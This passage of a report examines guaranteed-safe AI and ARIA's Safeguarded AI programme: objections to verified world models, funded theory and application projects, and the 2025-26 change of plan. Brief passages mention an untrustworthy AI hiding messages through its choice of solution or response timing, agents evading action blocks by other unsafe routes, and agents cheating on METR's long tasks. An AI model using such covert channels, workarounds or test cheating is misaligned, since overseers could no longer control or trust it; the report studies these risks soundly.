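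Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model leaves the problem unsolved, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. The temperature example shows that a lot can depend on one number.

### What a wrong model costs

The machine in that example starts at level 3 and fails at level 10, and its certificate assumes that the temperature rises with probability 1/3 at each step. If the true probability is 0.4, a fall is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as a rise, and the chance of failure is

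(1.5³ − 1) / (1.5¹⁰ − 1) = 2.375 / 56.67 ≈ 4.2%.

The certificate still passes its check. By the same formula, the machine stays within the 1% limit only if the true probability is below about 34.6%, 1.3 percentage points above the assumed value. Even if exactly a third of the observed steps were rises, engineers would need about 3,500 observations to be 95% confident that the true probability is below that 34.6% threshold.

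One remedy is to assume only that the probability is at most 0.4. The function 1.5<sup>x−10</sup> is a valid certificate for that whole range, even if the probability changes from one step to the next. But it proves only that the chance of failure from level 3 is at most 5.9%. No certificate could prove a bound below 1%, because the real chance is 4.2% in the worst case. To get below 1%, the engineers would have to improve the cooling or let the machine start only from level 1, where the worst case is about 0.9%. Assuming a wider range makes the guarantee more reliable but limits how freely the operator can use the machine.

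The other remedy is to monitor the machine while it runs. If the true probability is 0.4, a run lasts about 13 steps on average. To tell 0.4 from 1/3 with a 5% chance of error either way, a monitor needs about 560 steps, or more than 40 runs. One or two of those runs would typically end in failure before the monitor had enough evidence.

A backup that takes over whenever the temperature reaches level 7 would act much sooner, and engineers wouldn't need to know the probability to use it. But if the original model is right, the backup interrupts 5.5% of runs, and only about one in eight of those would have failed. If the probability is 0.4, it interrupts about 15% of runs. Engineers also have to prove that the backup can cool the machine from level 7, and that proof also relies on assumptions.

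Dickson expected any guarantees to cover only short periods. A good backup makes this less of a problem. Ammann points out that in the simplex architecture, the verifier only has to look about two steps ahead to check that the backup can still recover. Hatfield-Dodds commented that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. Engineers can reasonably reply that their guarantee depends on a model and that the monitor checks the model, but they would then be conceding that the word "guarantee" is too strong.

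Blocking unsafe actions can severely limit what AI agents built on language models accomplish. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies. In one, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single result, and the reviewers gave most of the field's main findings their lowest rating for certainty.

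### Where models might be good enough

Ammann limits the approach to fields that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots, and problems that depend on what particular people do. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe narrow, closed fields when they argue the method is feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue it is important. This is a good criticism of the case for the method as a whole, although a safe controller for a power grid would still be useful.

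Dalrymple and colleagues replied more generally that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models of the world are possible. That may be true, but people would have to be able to read and audit such a model. In the same paper, they accept that modelling human behaviour may mean giving up either clarity or accuracy.

Omohundro argued in the comments on Dickson's essay that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have reliable models built on them. Another commenter answered that engineers usually choose their approximations for each application and fit them to experiments. Nobody given only the basic laws could work out in detail how water freezes under pressure. The commenter's point matters more for safety, because an engineer needs to know how far a particular approximation can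 be wrong.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but describes verifiable world models as "challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models that are simple enough to analyse formally and have a measured error. That error would be the number missing from the temperature example, though it would apply only to conditions like those in which the agent learned. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review citing 163 works, warns that a system that predicts well can still be unsafe, because errors can also enter through its sensors, memory, planning or actions.

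The objection therefore still holds for open settings such as a city street or a conversation. For a well-understood industrial system, it depends on whether the controller is still useful enough given the model's margin of error. Only a working demonstration can settle this, and Hatfield-Dodds said he would love to see one.

### Can anyone write down what harm is?

Dickson gives misinformation as an example of a harm that is hard to specify. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Whether a chatbot's answer does harm may depend on who repeats it and where.

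Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm is a vague idea with disputed borderline cases. They also describe a danger in replacing it with something easier to measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people or an AI optimise for it, so a number that normally tracks harm may stop doing so when a powerful AI searches for any way to satisfy it. More capable AI therefore needs a more precise specification.

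Ammann replied that engineers don't need a general definition of harm. They can list the conditions a particular system must avoid, such as dangerous voltages, and state separately what it should achieve. If the system has a backup, they can require even less of the main controller, which only has to stay within the range from which the backup can recover. This is a good answer for a power grid, where engineers already set such limits, but it does not help with an AI that gives advice or negotiates.

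Ammann's reply also explains why the 2024 plan called for a proof that each solution is unique. Without one, an untrustworthy AI could hide a message in its choice of solution. If only one solution is acceptable, the AI can either give it or refuse, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. A commenter pointed out that the AI could still signal through how long it takes to answer. Most engineering problems also have many acceptable solutions, and for those Ammann would settle for a limit on how much information the choice could carry, which gives weaker protection.

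Some critics think the limits are theoretical as well as practical. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This worst-case result does not rule out good specifications for particular machines. But the critics have largely won the argument about harm in general, since Ammann defends only specifications for particular settings.

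### Are proofs about AI out of reach?

Hatfield-Dodds called the weights of large AI models "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has billions of them, far more than verification tools can handle. A proof that treats the model's rounded numbers as exact may also fail to describe what the computer actually calculates.

Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but they say the objection addresses the wrong system, because the gatekeeper plan needs proofs only about the controller, not the large model that produces it. The controller may also be a neural network, but it has to be small enough to verify. Its size limits which tasks it can do, so the objection still restricts the plan but doesn't rule it out.

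A second version of the objection comes from the theory of computation, and it applies to ordinary programs as well. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that must never open a safe. It searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. Mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. A gatekeeper could approve this program only by proving it. More generally, no set of rules with checkable evidence can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one.

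A time limit makes the question answerable, but in the worst case the gatekeeper has to run the program for nearly all of that time. A gatekeeper can avoid this problem by refusing any program that comes without a proof. It will then reject some safe programs, which is acceptable if the useful ones can be written in a form that is easy to verify. Omohundro had made this point in his reply to Dickson, arguing that engineers don't need to verify every possible program because they can design theirs for verification. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the worst cases are rare unless someone constructs them deliberately. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) identifies a similar limit and recommends verifying individual cases instead of trying to describe all safe behaviour. The gatekeeper already does this when it checks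 one controller at a time.

### Would guarantees come too late?

Dickson accepted that AI would help people find proofs but doubted that it would soon help them build models or write specifications. He argued that experts had already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, so AI at the level of a human expert would only add more experts. He thought real help would come only from AI far beyond human ability, and that the danger would have arrived by then.

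Ammann expected help much sooner. AI provers' success rate on miniF2F, a standard set of mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. She thought that AI could assist modellers as it already assisted programmers, by suggesting additions and finding counterexamples, while people checked the result. In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026. They were right, and AI now writes computer-checked proofs of important new theorems.

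The doubt about finding proofs is therefore much weaker now. Dickson also underrated what a large and cheap supply of expert work can achieve. His doubts about models and specifications are harder to dismiss, because an AI can use a proof checker to test whether its proof is right but has no comparable way to test whether a model matches a real power grid.

Faster AI progress also leaves less time to develop such guarantees. In ARIA's November 2025 announcement, Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He concluded that the programme had to make an impact sooner, and that software offered quicker feedback than physical systems. A guarantee that depends on years of careful modelling could now arrive after companies have deployed much more powerful AI without it.

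### Would anyone use gatekeepers voluntarily?

The agreement Dalrymple hoped for between rivals would work only if AI with guarantees could earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn, and if it was needed for less than 15 years. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked what share of economically valuable work could be checked in this way. Whether the 5% can be reached depends on that share, and Ammann's reply contains no estimate of it.

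Hatfield-Dodds expected ordinary machine learning to win wherever it works best. He also thought that an AI restricted to solving set problems would not stay restricted, because a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically. Omohundro answered that people can get what they want from an AI that only returns solutions with proofs, and that governments could control the large data centres powerful AI needs. But he also noted that models small enough for a phone might soon be dangerous, which would make such control much harder.

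Dalrymple and colleagues argued that costs would fall with use because developers could reuse a specification and world model for each new AI. That is plausible for a power grid whose equipment changes slowly, but less so where the surroundings change as fast as the AI does.

A buyer also has to know that a proof describes the machine in use. Dickson thought this would require constant inspection of hardware and code, which AI companies were unlikely to accept. Ammann suggested cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, but conceded that people would still have to trust the hardware.

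In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark gave the most direct answer, which is to make gatekeepers compulsory. He would ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety limits, as American law bans the sale of drugs without them. A ban would remove the competitive disadvantage within one country, but regulators would need to judge whether the limits were sound, and other countries would have to follow. So far the sceptics have been right about adoption. Ammann wrote in the 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely" and that the programme no longer depended on it.

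### Which objections also apply to software?

Proofs about software avoid some of these problems, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the computer it runs on. The table compares the objections.

| Objection | Does it apply to proofs about software? | Effect of AI progress since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The world is too complex to model | Only partly, through assumptions about hardware and configuration | Small |
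| Nobody can specify harm | Yes, because a specification can miss what people want | Some help with drafting, much less with checking |
| Large neural networks are beyond proof | No, if the AI only writes the program | Small |
| Guarantees would come too late | Much less, since finding proofs was the main expense | Much weaker for proofs |
| Nobody would adopt gatekeepers | Less, since a buyer can install a verified program without restricting AI | Stronger, since there is less time to reach agreement |

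Even the critics support this use. Dickson wanted more verification of the code that runs power plants and water treatment, and Hatfield-Dodds said he was "broadly a fan" of AI that produces verified software. But he denied that it could replace work on making AI itself safe. One commenter replied that the two are connected, because AI companies need secure computers to stop hostile states from stealing their models. Both points are sound, because verified software can keep out an attacker, human or AI, but does not control what an AI does with access somebody has given it.

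The main remaining difficulty for software is the specification. As one commenter on Dickson's essay explained, a programmer can specify that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is far harder to specify that the program never sends a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because that requirement concerns every system the program might reach, not only the program itself.

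Simple requests can be ambiguous too. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every repeated number, which leaves 1, 3, 4. An AI can write a correct program and proof for either, and no proof checker can determine which the user meant. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) likewise says that automatic checks find errors in the form of a specification but do not show that it matches the user's intention.

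AI often gets this step wrong. On one test reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, only 25% to 34% of AI translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Experts make mistakes too. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automatic test found the mistake by changing correct outputs into wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them.

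Such tests need examples of correct output, and only the user can ultimately say what is correct. One tool Lahiri describes, TiCoder, finds inputs for which possible programs give different results and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The tasks were short benchmark problems, for which a few questions can settle what the user wants. The specification of an operating system contains far more decisions, and the people who approve it have to understand it.

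## What the funded teams have produced, 2024 to 2026

The teams ARIA funded through Safeguarded AI in 2024 and 2025 produced new mathematics, preparatory work on particular industries, and a way of checking chip designs that beat established tools in tests. Only a working demonstration could settle the argument over guaranteed safe AI, and the programme has not produced one. ARIA cancelled the parts of the programme that would have trained and deployed the controllers.

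| Part of the programme | Teams | Money | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory (TA1.1) | 22 projects | About £5.4 million planned | 15 active, 7 closed |
| Backend and interfaces (TA1.2 and TA1.3) | 3 to 6 planned | £14.2 million planned | Continuing |
| Society and law (TA1.4) | 6 | £3.1 million awarded | All awards due to have ended by October |
| Machine learning (TA2) | Up to 5 | £1 million for proposals | Cancelled |
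| Applications (TA3) | 9 | £5.4 million planned for the first phase | Second phase cancelled |

### Who received the money

ARIA had planned 10 to 16 theory awards, but its *Funded projects* lists 22. Some grants were small. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* reports grants of £682,000 for Sam Staton's work on probability, £234,000 for Alessandro Abate's on certifying AI agents, and £85,000 for Nobuko Yoshida's on programs that communicate with one another. By August 2026 ARIA had marked seven projects as closed, including Yoshida's, without giving reasons. The closures do not necessarily indicate failure, since ARIA had always planned to spend less on theory after the first year.

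ARIA's (2025) call for teams to turn the theory into software offered 27 months of work on the backend and 30 months on the interfaces, and ARIA could stop either after 12 months. ARIA's published awards do not name the technical area, so this money is hard to trace. Two awards from June 2025 fit the timing: £574,961 to Adjoint Labs and a one-month letter of intent for £44,099 to HASH, a software start-up. Together they come to about 4% of the £14.2 million budgeted for the platform, so most of the money must have come later if ARIA kept to its budget.

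The six society and law teams are easier to match to their awards, which appear in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for January to March and in the next quarterly list. Birmingham received two Safeguarded AI awards in early 2025, and the table shows the more likely match.

| Team | Subject | Award | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Warwick | Combining many people's safety preferences into one specification | £1,150,801 | 16 |
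| AI & Democracy Foundation | Public deliberation about specifications | £849,988 | 18 |
| University of Birmingham, with a German security institute | Verifying an AI's safety without revealing private information | £583,279 | 17 |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Better formal models of society | £299,367 | 18 |
| Centre for Future Generations | Governance of organisations that develop advanced AI | £152,625 | 6 |
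| Institute for Law & AI | AI that follows the law | £34,272 | 9 |

The awards add up to £3.07 million, a little less than the £3.4 million ARIA had planned. ARIA's page on these teams describes what they would study but reports no findings. The Warwick project addresses how a society decides what level of risk to write into a specification, a problem the framework paper left open.

The machine-learning part ended before anyone trained an AI. According to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, teams had three and a half months to write proposals for the £18 million award. In its call for this phase, ARIA (2025) expected each team to have one or two full-time people. In the June 2025 call for the full award, ARIA said it had funded "a handful of teams". Applicants could write up to 10 pages on technical questions and up to 40 on the organisation they would build, including its legal form, board,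 security and income, so the teams spent much of their time designing an institution. They also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA planned to announce its choice on 17 November 2025, but it cancelled the award.

Other awards do not fit neatly into any part. Metaculus, a forecasting company, received £497,156 in June 2025. In February 2026, after the change of plan, ARIA gave £186,017 to Timaeus Research, which studies how neural networks develop as they learn (ARIA, 2026).

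### Yoshua Bengio's role

ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) announced the appointment on 7 August 2024. Bengio had won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. He was to advise on science and strategy across the programme, especially on machine learning and applications. His own research plan at the time, "Cautious Scientist AI", also aimed for strong assurance that an AI would not take harmful actions. When ARIA called for expressions of interest in running the machine-learning organisation, it said that Bengio and Dalrymple would support the organisation.

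That organisation was never created, and ARIA also dropped the second phase of the applications Bengio was to advise on. In November 2026, the team list on ARIA's programme page includes Dalrymple, as technical advisor, but not Bengio. ARIA does not appear to have announced that Bengio's role has ended, so his formal position is unclear. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him, introduces him as scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025. There he is working on a different approach to safety, changing how developers train an AI so that it becomes honest. His clearest documented contribution to guaranteed safe AI is the framework paper, which appeared three months before ARIA appointed him.

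### A neural network as proof that a chip design works

The strongest test results are in *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges partial support from the programme. Mirco Giacobbe, at the University of Birmingham, leads one of the theory projects. Two of his three co-authors on the paper worked at Amazon Web Services.

Nobody can repair a design fault in a chip after the chip is made. The median custom chip project spends 60% of its time on verification. Model checkers are programs that try to prove that every possible run of a design meets its specification, but they can take days to check even a small circuit. Engineers therefore often check only a limited number of steps, although many specifications require something to keep happening forever.

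One of the paper's examples is a buffer that holds up to seven packets. Its controller adds one packet at a time until the buffer is full, removes one at a time until it is empty, then repeats. The specification says the buffer must become full and become empty again and again, forever. A suitable score can establish this, which no finite test can do.

Each state's score is the number of steps until the buffer is next full, plus one. An empty buffer that is starting to fill scores 8. The score falls by one at each step and reaches 1 when the buffer is full. One step later, with six packets left and the controller emptying the buffer, the score rises to 14.

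If the buffer never became full again after some moment, its score would have to fall at every step forever, which is impossible for a whole number that cannot go below 1. So the buffer must become full again. A second score, which counts the steps until the buffer is next empty, proves the other half of the specification.

Computer scientists call such a score a ranking function. It is a certificate, like the danger score for the overheating machine, but there is no chance involved, and it has to fall whenever the design is in a state that could lead to a violation. For a real design nobody knows the right formula in advance, so Giacobbe and colleagues train a neural network to supply it:

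1. They run the design with random inputs and record each state together with the next one.
2. They train the network until its score behaves correctly on every recorded pair. A small error is not good enough, because it would mean that the recorded data already contradict the proof.
3. They convert the network to whole-number arithmetic, so that the checked version is exactly the one that computes the score.
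4. A solver searches for any single step, from any possible state, on which the score misbehaves. If it proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate. If it finds one, they add that step to the training data and try again.

The solver only has to check one step at a time, because a rule that holds at every step holds throughout every run. The network is also tiny, with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons.

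Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 tasks, made by varying the size of ten common hardware designs. They compared their tool with two leading academic model checkers and two unnamed commercial ones, giving each tool up to five hours per task. One of the commercial tools completed none of the tasks. The table lists three designs separately (a display driver, a delay circuit and a counter) because they account for almost half the tasks.

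| Tool | All 194 tasks | Three designs (95 tasks) | Other seven designs (99 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural method | 180 | 95 | 85 |
| Better commercial tool | 156 | 59 | 97 |
| nuXmv (academic) | 117 | 58 | 59 |
| ABC (academic) | 57 | 27 | 30 |

The neural method was faster than both academic tools on 67% of tasks and at least ten times faster on 34%. In under eight minutes it completed as many tasks as nuXmv completed in five hours. Its lead over the commercial tool comes entirely from the three designs. On the other seven, the commercial tool completed 12 more tasks than the neural method. Ten of those involved a video circuit on which the neural method failed every time, because training got stuck before the error reached zero. The method was also slow on easy problems, taking a few minutes on a serial transmitter that the other tools verified in under a second.

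The 2024 plan relied on certificates being hard to find and easy to check. In these tests, training the network was quicker than checking it on 97% of tasks, and the first candidate passed in all but four of the cases where training succeeded. Checking a certificate is still far easier than proving the specification directly, but the solver, rather than training, limits how large a design the method can handle.

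ARIA deserves only part of the credit for the paper, which appeared in October 2024, a few months after the programme began. Abate and Giacobbe had already released a tool in 2021 that trains neural networks as certificates. The method also avoids the hardest problem critics raised about guaranteed safe AI, modelling things like the weather or a driver, because a chip's design file already describes exactly how the chip should behave. Giacobbe's ARIA project, still active in 2026, is meant to extend this kind of certificate to systems that involve chance, such as power grids.

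### Combining the certificates of parts

In the earlier example of a system with six quantities, a verifier had to check a trillion cells. If engineers could split that system into three parts, each with two quantities and one outside input, the verifier would have to check only three million. The engineers would then need a reliable way to combine the three results.

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) presents a general method that builds on a technique from the 1980s, in which engineers prove that if a part's inputs meet an assumption, the part stays safe and its outputs meet a guarantee. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers each lead a theory project, and both credit ARIA grants.

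Engineers might prove separately that a cooling plant delivers water below 20 degrees as long as it has power, and that the computer room it cools stays below 30 degrees as long as its water arrives below 25. The plant's guarantee implies the room's assumption, so the room stays below 30 degrees as long as the plant has power, and the engineers don't have to analyse the two together. If the plant could guarantee only water below 27 degrees, both proofs would still be correct, but together they would not show that the room stays below 30.

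The rule also covers parts that feed each other, where each part's safety depends on the other's. It avoids circular reasoning because an output in these models depends only on a part's current state. If both parts are safe now, both outputs meet their guarantees now. Both inputs then meet their assumptions, so both parts are safe at the next step, and the same argument applies to each step after that.

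A second rule lets engineers work with simplified models. If every behaviour of a detailed system corresponds to a behaviour of a simpler one, a certificate for the simpler system also covers the detailed one. The proof of seL4 used a similar idea to link the C code to a shorter specification.

For systems that change continuously, the certificate is a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity that falls as a system settles. Let *x* measure how far one component is from its normal state, and let *y* measure the same for a second component that the first one pushes. Each drifts back towards normal, while an outside disturbance *a* pushes the first. Their rates of change are

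*x*′ = −*x* + *a* and *y*′ = −*y* + *x*.

Because 2*xa* is never more than *x*² + *a*², the quantity *x*² grows at a rate of at most *a*² − *x*². In the same way, *y*² grows at a rate of at most *x*² − *y*². If engineers simply add the two certificates, the *x*² terms cancel and leave *a*² − *y*². This no longer shows that the first component settles. Counting the first certificate twice solves the problem:

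2(*a*² − *x*²) + (*x*² − *y*²) = 2*a*² − *x*² − *y*².

Without a disturbance, 2*x*² + *y*² now falls until both components are back to normal, so it is a certificate for the pair. This requires the first component to settle strongly enough to offset its push on the second. Capucci and Myers call this margin "slack" and show how to track it as engineers join more parts.

Control engineers already knew that stable components remain stable in a chain like this one, and Capucci and Myers cite the earlier result. They add a common framework that also covers ordinary computing machines and decisions under uncertainty. The framework is not yet fully uniform, because their general construction does not handle Lyapunov functions and they had to build a separate construction for those. The paper contains no software and no test on a real system, and they leave practical tools to later work. The paper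 also shows the theory teams drawing on each other, as ARIA had hoped. Capucci and Myers combine the interests of two projects and thank the leaders of two others, Giacobbe and the philosopher David Corfield, for discussions.

### Why the theory relies on category theory

At least nine of the 22 theory projects have titles that refer to category theory or its tools. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and any arrow from A to B combines with any arrow from B to C to make an arrow from A to C. Hoare triples, the building blocks of proofs about software, fit this pattern, with conditions as the objects and programs as the arrows.

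A theorem that uses only the rules for joining arrows holds for anything that joins in the same way. This suited Dalrymple's plan to connect models from different fields. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025), whose approach Capucci and Myers follow, argues that researchers need not agree on what a "system" is. An electrical engineer can keep using circuit diagrams and an epidemiologist differential equations, as long as both state how their parts fit together. Mathematicians can then ask whether a certificate still holds once the parts are joined, as the cooling plant example required.

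It is not clear that category theory will prove useful here, and the programme has produced little evidence so far. ARIA's programme page features a Quanta Magazine article in which Natalie Wolchover asks whether the most abstract mathematics can make the world a better place. Giacobbe's method, which has the best test results, does not use category theory. Capucci and Myers' worked example recovers something engineers already knew, and an engineer joining only two components can do the algebra by hand.

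Any large benefit would come when many teams connect different kinds of model in the same software, which depends on a platform ARIA did not expect to have before autumn 2027. In September 2026, when the theorists were due to hand over their definition of the language, ARIA still described the definition as the "intended output", though the text may have been out of date. ARIA's move to software has also made it less urgent to combine models of grids and epidemics. Still, the lack of applications after two years is weak evidence that the approach has failed, because Codd's relational model, ARIA's own comparison, took years to reach commercial databases.

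The theory teams are still publishing. *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (2026), for example, appeared in November. It lists a Safeguarded AI grant alongside funding from the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the US Air Force's research office, so it is unclear how much of the work would have happened without ARIA.

### Medicines, power grids and business processes

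The application teams worked closest to the real systems that the 2024 plan was meant to protect. ARIA called for ten of these teams (ARIA, 2024) and chose nine. In this first phase, ARIA wanted them to establish what users needed, find data and set benchmarks, but did not require them to build a working controller.

Eight awards from early 2025 appear to belong to this group, judging by their recipients and length. They total £4.03 million:

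- University of Oxford: £769,154 and £499,999
- University of Birmingham: £623,522
- Mind Foundry, an AI company: £549,324
- University of Exeter: £504,257
- Net AI, which makes software for mobile networks: £501,900
- University of York: £460,329
- Lindus Health, which runs clinical trials: £119,189

The ninth team, led by HASH, studied how drug companies supply medicines. According to ARIA's programme page, its leaders, Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains. They then built mathematical models of the processes and a library to draw them from, and identified the uses of AI that looked most promising. By November 2026 they were working with companies to build and test products that would cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

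The interviews and models are progress on modelling the world, which critics considered the hardest problem. They also show how much human work comes before any proof, since one industry took more than 80 interviews. But ARIA's account includes no figures for costs or delays and no controller with a checked certificate. It says the team "validated" its chosen applications but doesn't explain how, so this could mean only that people in the industry agreed with the choices.

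The two Oxford projects are known mainly from their plans. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes SAGEflex, which concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect to its grid. Small changes in when these devices use power could free as much energy as several large power stations produce, but there are too many devices for one central controller. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each device's own software learns by trial and error to work with the others. Grid operators have not adopted the technique because it lacks safety guarantees. Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster planned to write safety specifications, a graded set of test problems, and software that other researchers could use to compare methods.

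Yoshida and Dave Parker lead the second project, which is about AI that runs business processes, such as handling a company's orders. They planned to describe each process as a probabilistic model and analyse it with PRISM, a verification tool that can calculate, for example, how likely a process is to end in an error. Because PRISM already works, this project needed less from the rest of the programme than a grid controller would have.

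Seven of the eight awards were for 15 months and should have ended by about May 2026. The eighth, Mind Foundry's, lasted ten months. ARIA let all the projects run to their planned end but cancelled the second phase. In November 2026, ARIA still said it was considering extensions for a small number of "exceptional" teams, but it had not named any.

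## The plan changes and the director hands over, November 2025 to April 2026

Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, ARIA cancelled two parts of Safeguarded AI and replaced the programme's director. ARIA also got a new chief executive.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June 2025 | ARIA opens the competition for the £18 million machine-learning award |
| 27 June 2025 | ARIA announces that Ilan Gur will step down as chief executive |
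| 1 October 2025 | Published deadline for bids |
| 19 November 2025 | ARIA names Kathleen Fisher as the next chief executive |
| 28 November 2025 | ARIA explains publicly why it stopped the competition |
| Early 2026 | ARIA cancels the second phase of applications and turns to cybersecurity |
| February 2026 | Fisher takes over from Gur |
| Spring 2026 | Nora Ammann replaces David Dalrymple as programme director |

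### How ARIA stopped the competition

Dalrymple described the first decision in an interview that ARIA published on 28 November. He had told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and Antony Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would probably select no team. He expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon, so a dedicated organisation had become much less valuable. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said he had not thought of stopping so close to the deadline. He agreed quickly, and they called Gur, who said, "Great, let's do it."

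Dalrymple gave no date for this conversation. Bids were due on 1 October, so it probably took place in September, about two months before ARIA explained the decision.

Under ARIA's rules, the director recommends and the chief executive decides. In this case, Dalrymple could abandon the largest award in his programme after one conversation and one call. He had more freedom than he realised, and a colleague from outside the programme had to point this out. But everyone involved agreed, so the episode doesn't show what happens when a chief executive and a director disagree. Gur also had less reason to refuse a request to stop spending than a request to start.

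ARIA lost at most the £1 million it had set aside for preparing bids, but the applicants lost more. The teams that ARIA had paid to write full proposals had probably used most of their three and a half months. Other teams could apply at their own expense. Bidders had to find other funders, and ARIA had also encouraged them to bring letters from researchers who would join if the bid succeeded. Dalrymple didn't say how many teams were preparing bids or mention compensation. Still, stopping early was kinder than letting the teams finish, interviewing some of them in November and then rejecting them all.

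ARIA would have done better to decide before opening the competition. Dalrymple said he had changed his mind because of a trend across the last four or five frontier models, some of which were probably already public in June. ARIA also knew that general progress in AI might make the work unnecessary. In the call, it told applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed, and then to forecast how their own research and general progress in AI would improve the results. Their answers would have helped ARIA judge whether special training was still worth £18 million. If ARIA stopped the competition before the deadline, it probably did so without reading most of them.

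### The forecast about special training

The 2024 plan assumed that frontier models would need special training before they could produce good world models, controllers and certificates. Dei Vilkinsons, whose company HASH works on the programme, wrote in a company post in May 2026 that the programme no longer considered this training a prerequisite. Dalrymple's evidence for the change was that recent models had exceeded his expectations, both in his own experience and in measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

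*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

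For example, if an agent's odds of success halve whenever a task takes people twice as long, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only when tasks were as short as half an hour. The horizon does not measure how long an agent can work unsupervised, and agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people.

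OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In Safeguarded AI, a proof checker can reject bad attempts and let the AI try again. If proofs followed the same pattern, retrying would raise the success rate on such tasks from about half to about two thirds, but no further.

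The horizon then rose quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR researcher, puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in January 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, after METR corrected an earlier estimate of 14.5. It also reports METR's estimate that the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year. An earlier analysis, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put the growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

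Dalrymple did not give his original forecast in numbers. But anyone who extended the pre-2024 trend would have expected the horizon to grow about fivefold in 18 months, while doubling every 129 days makes it grow about nineteenfold. Specialists also underestimated progress. The METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and a month later found the ones for software engineering much too conservative.

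In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann cites as evidence a revision of the measure, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR retested 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. But by then the best models were becoming too capable for the tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had no figures for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and still had none in October. Cheating also inflates the results for long tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

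METR's figures therefore support Dalrymple's claim that AI improved faster than expected, but they are only indirect evidence that special training had become unnecessary. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier work. The tasks also do not test whether an AI can write an accurate model of a power grid. Dalrymple's expectation has proved right for mathematical proofs, which general-purpose AI now writes at a high level, but it is less certain for world models. HASH, which sells modelling software, continues to invest in AI for world modelling because it thinks the problem still matters.

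### From power grids to cybersecurity

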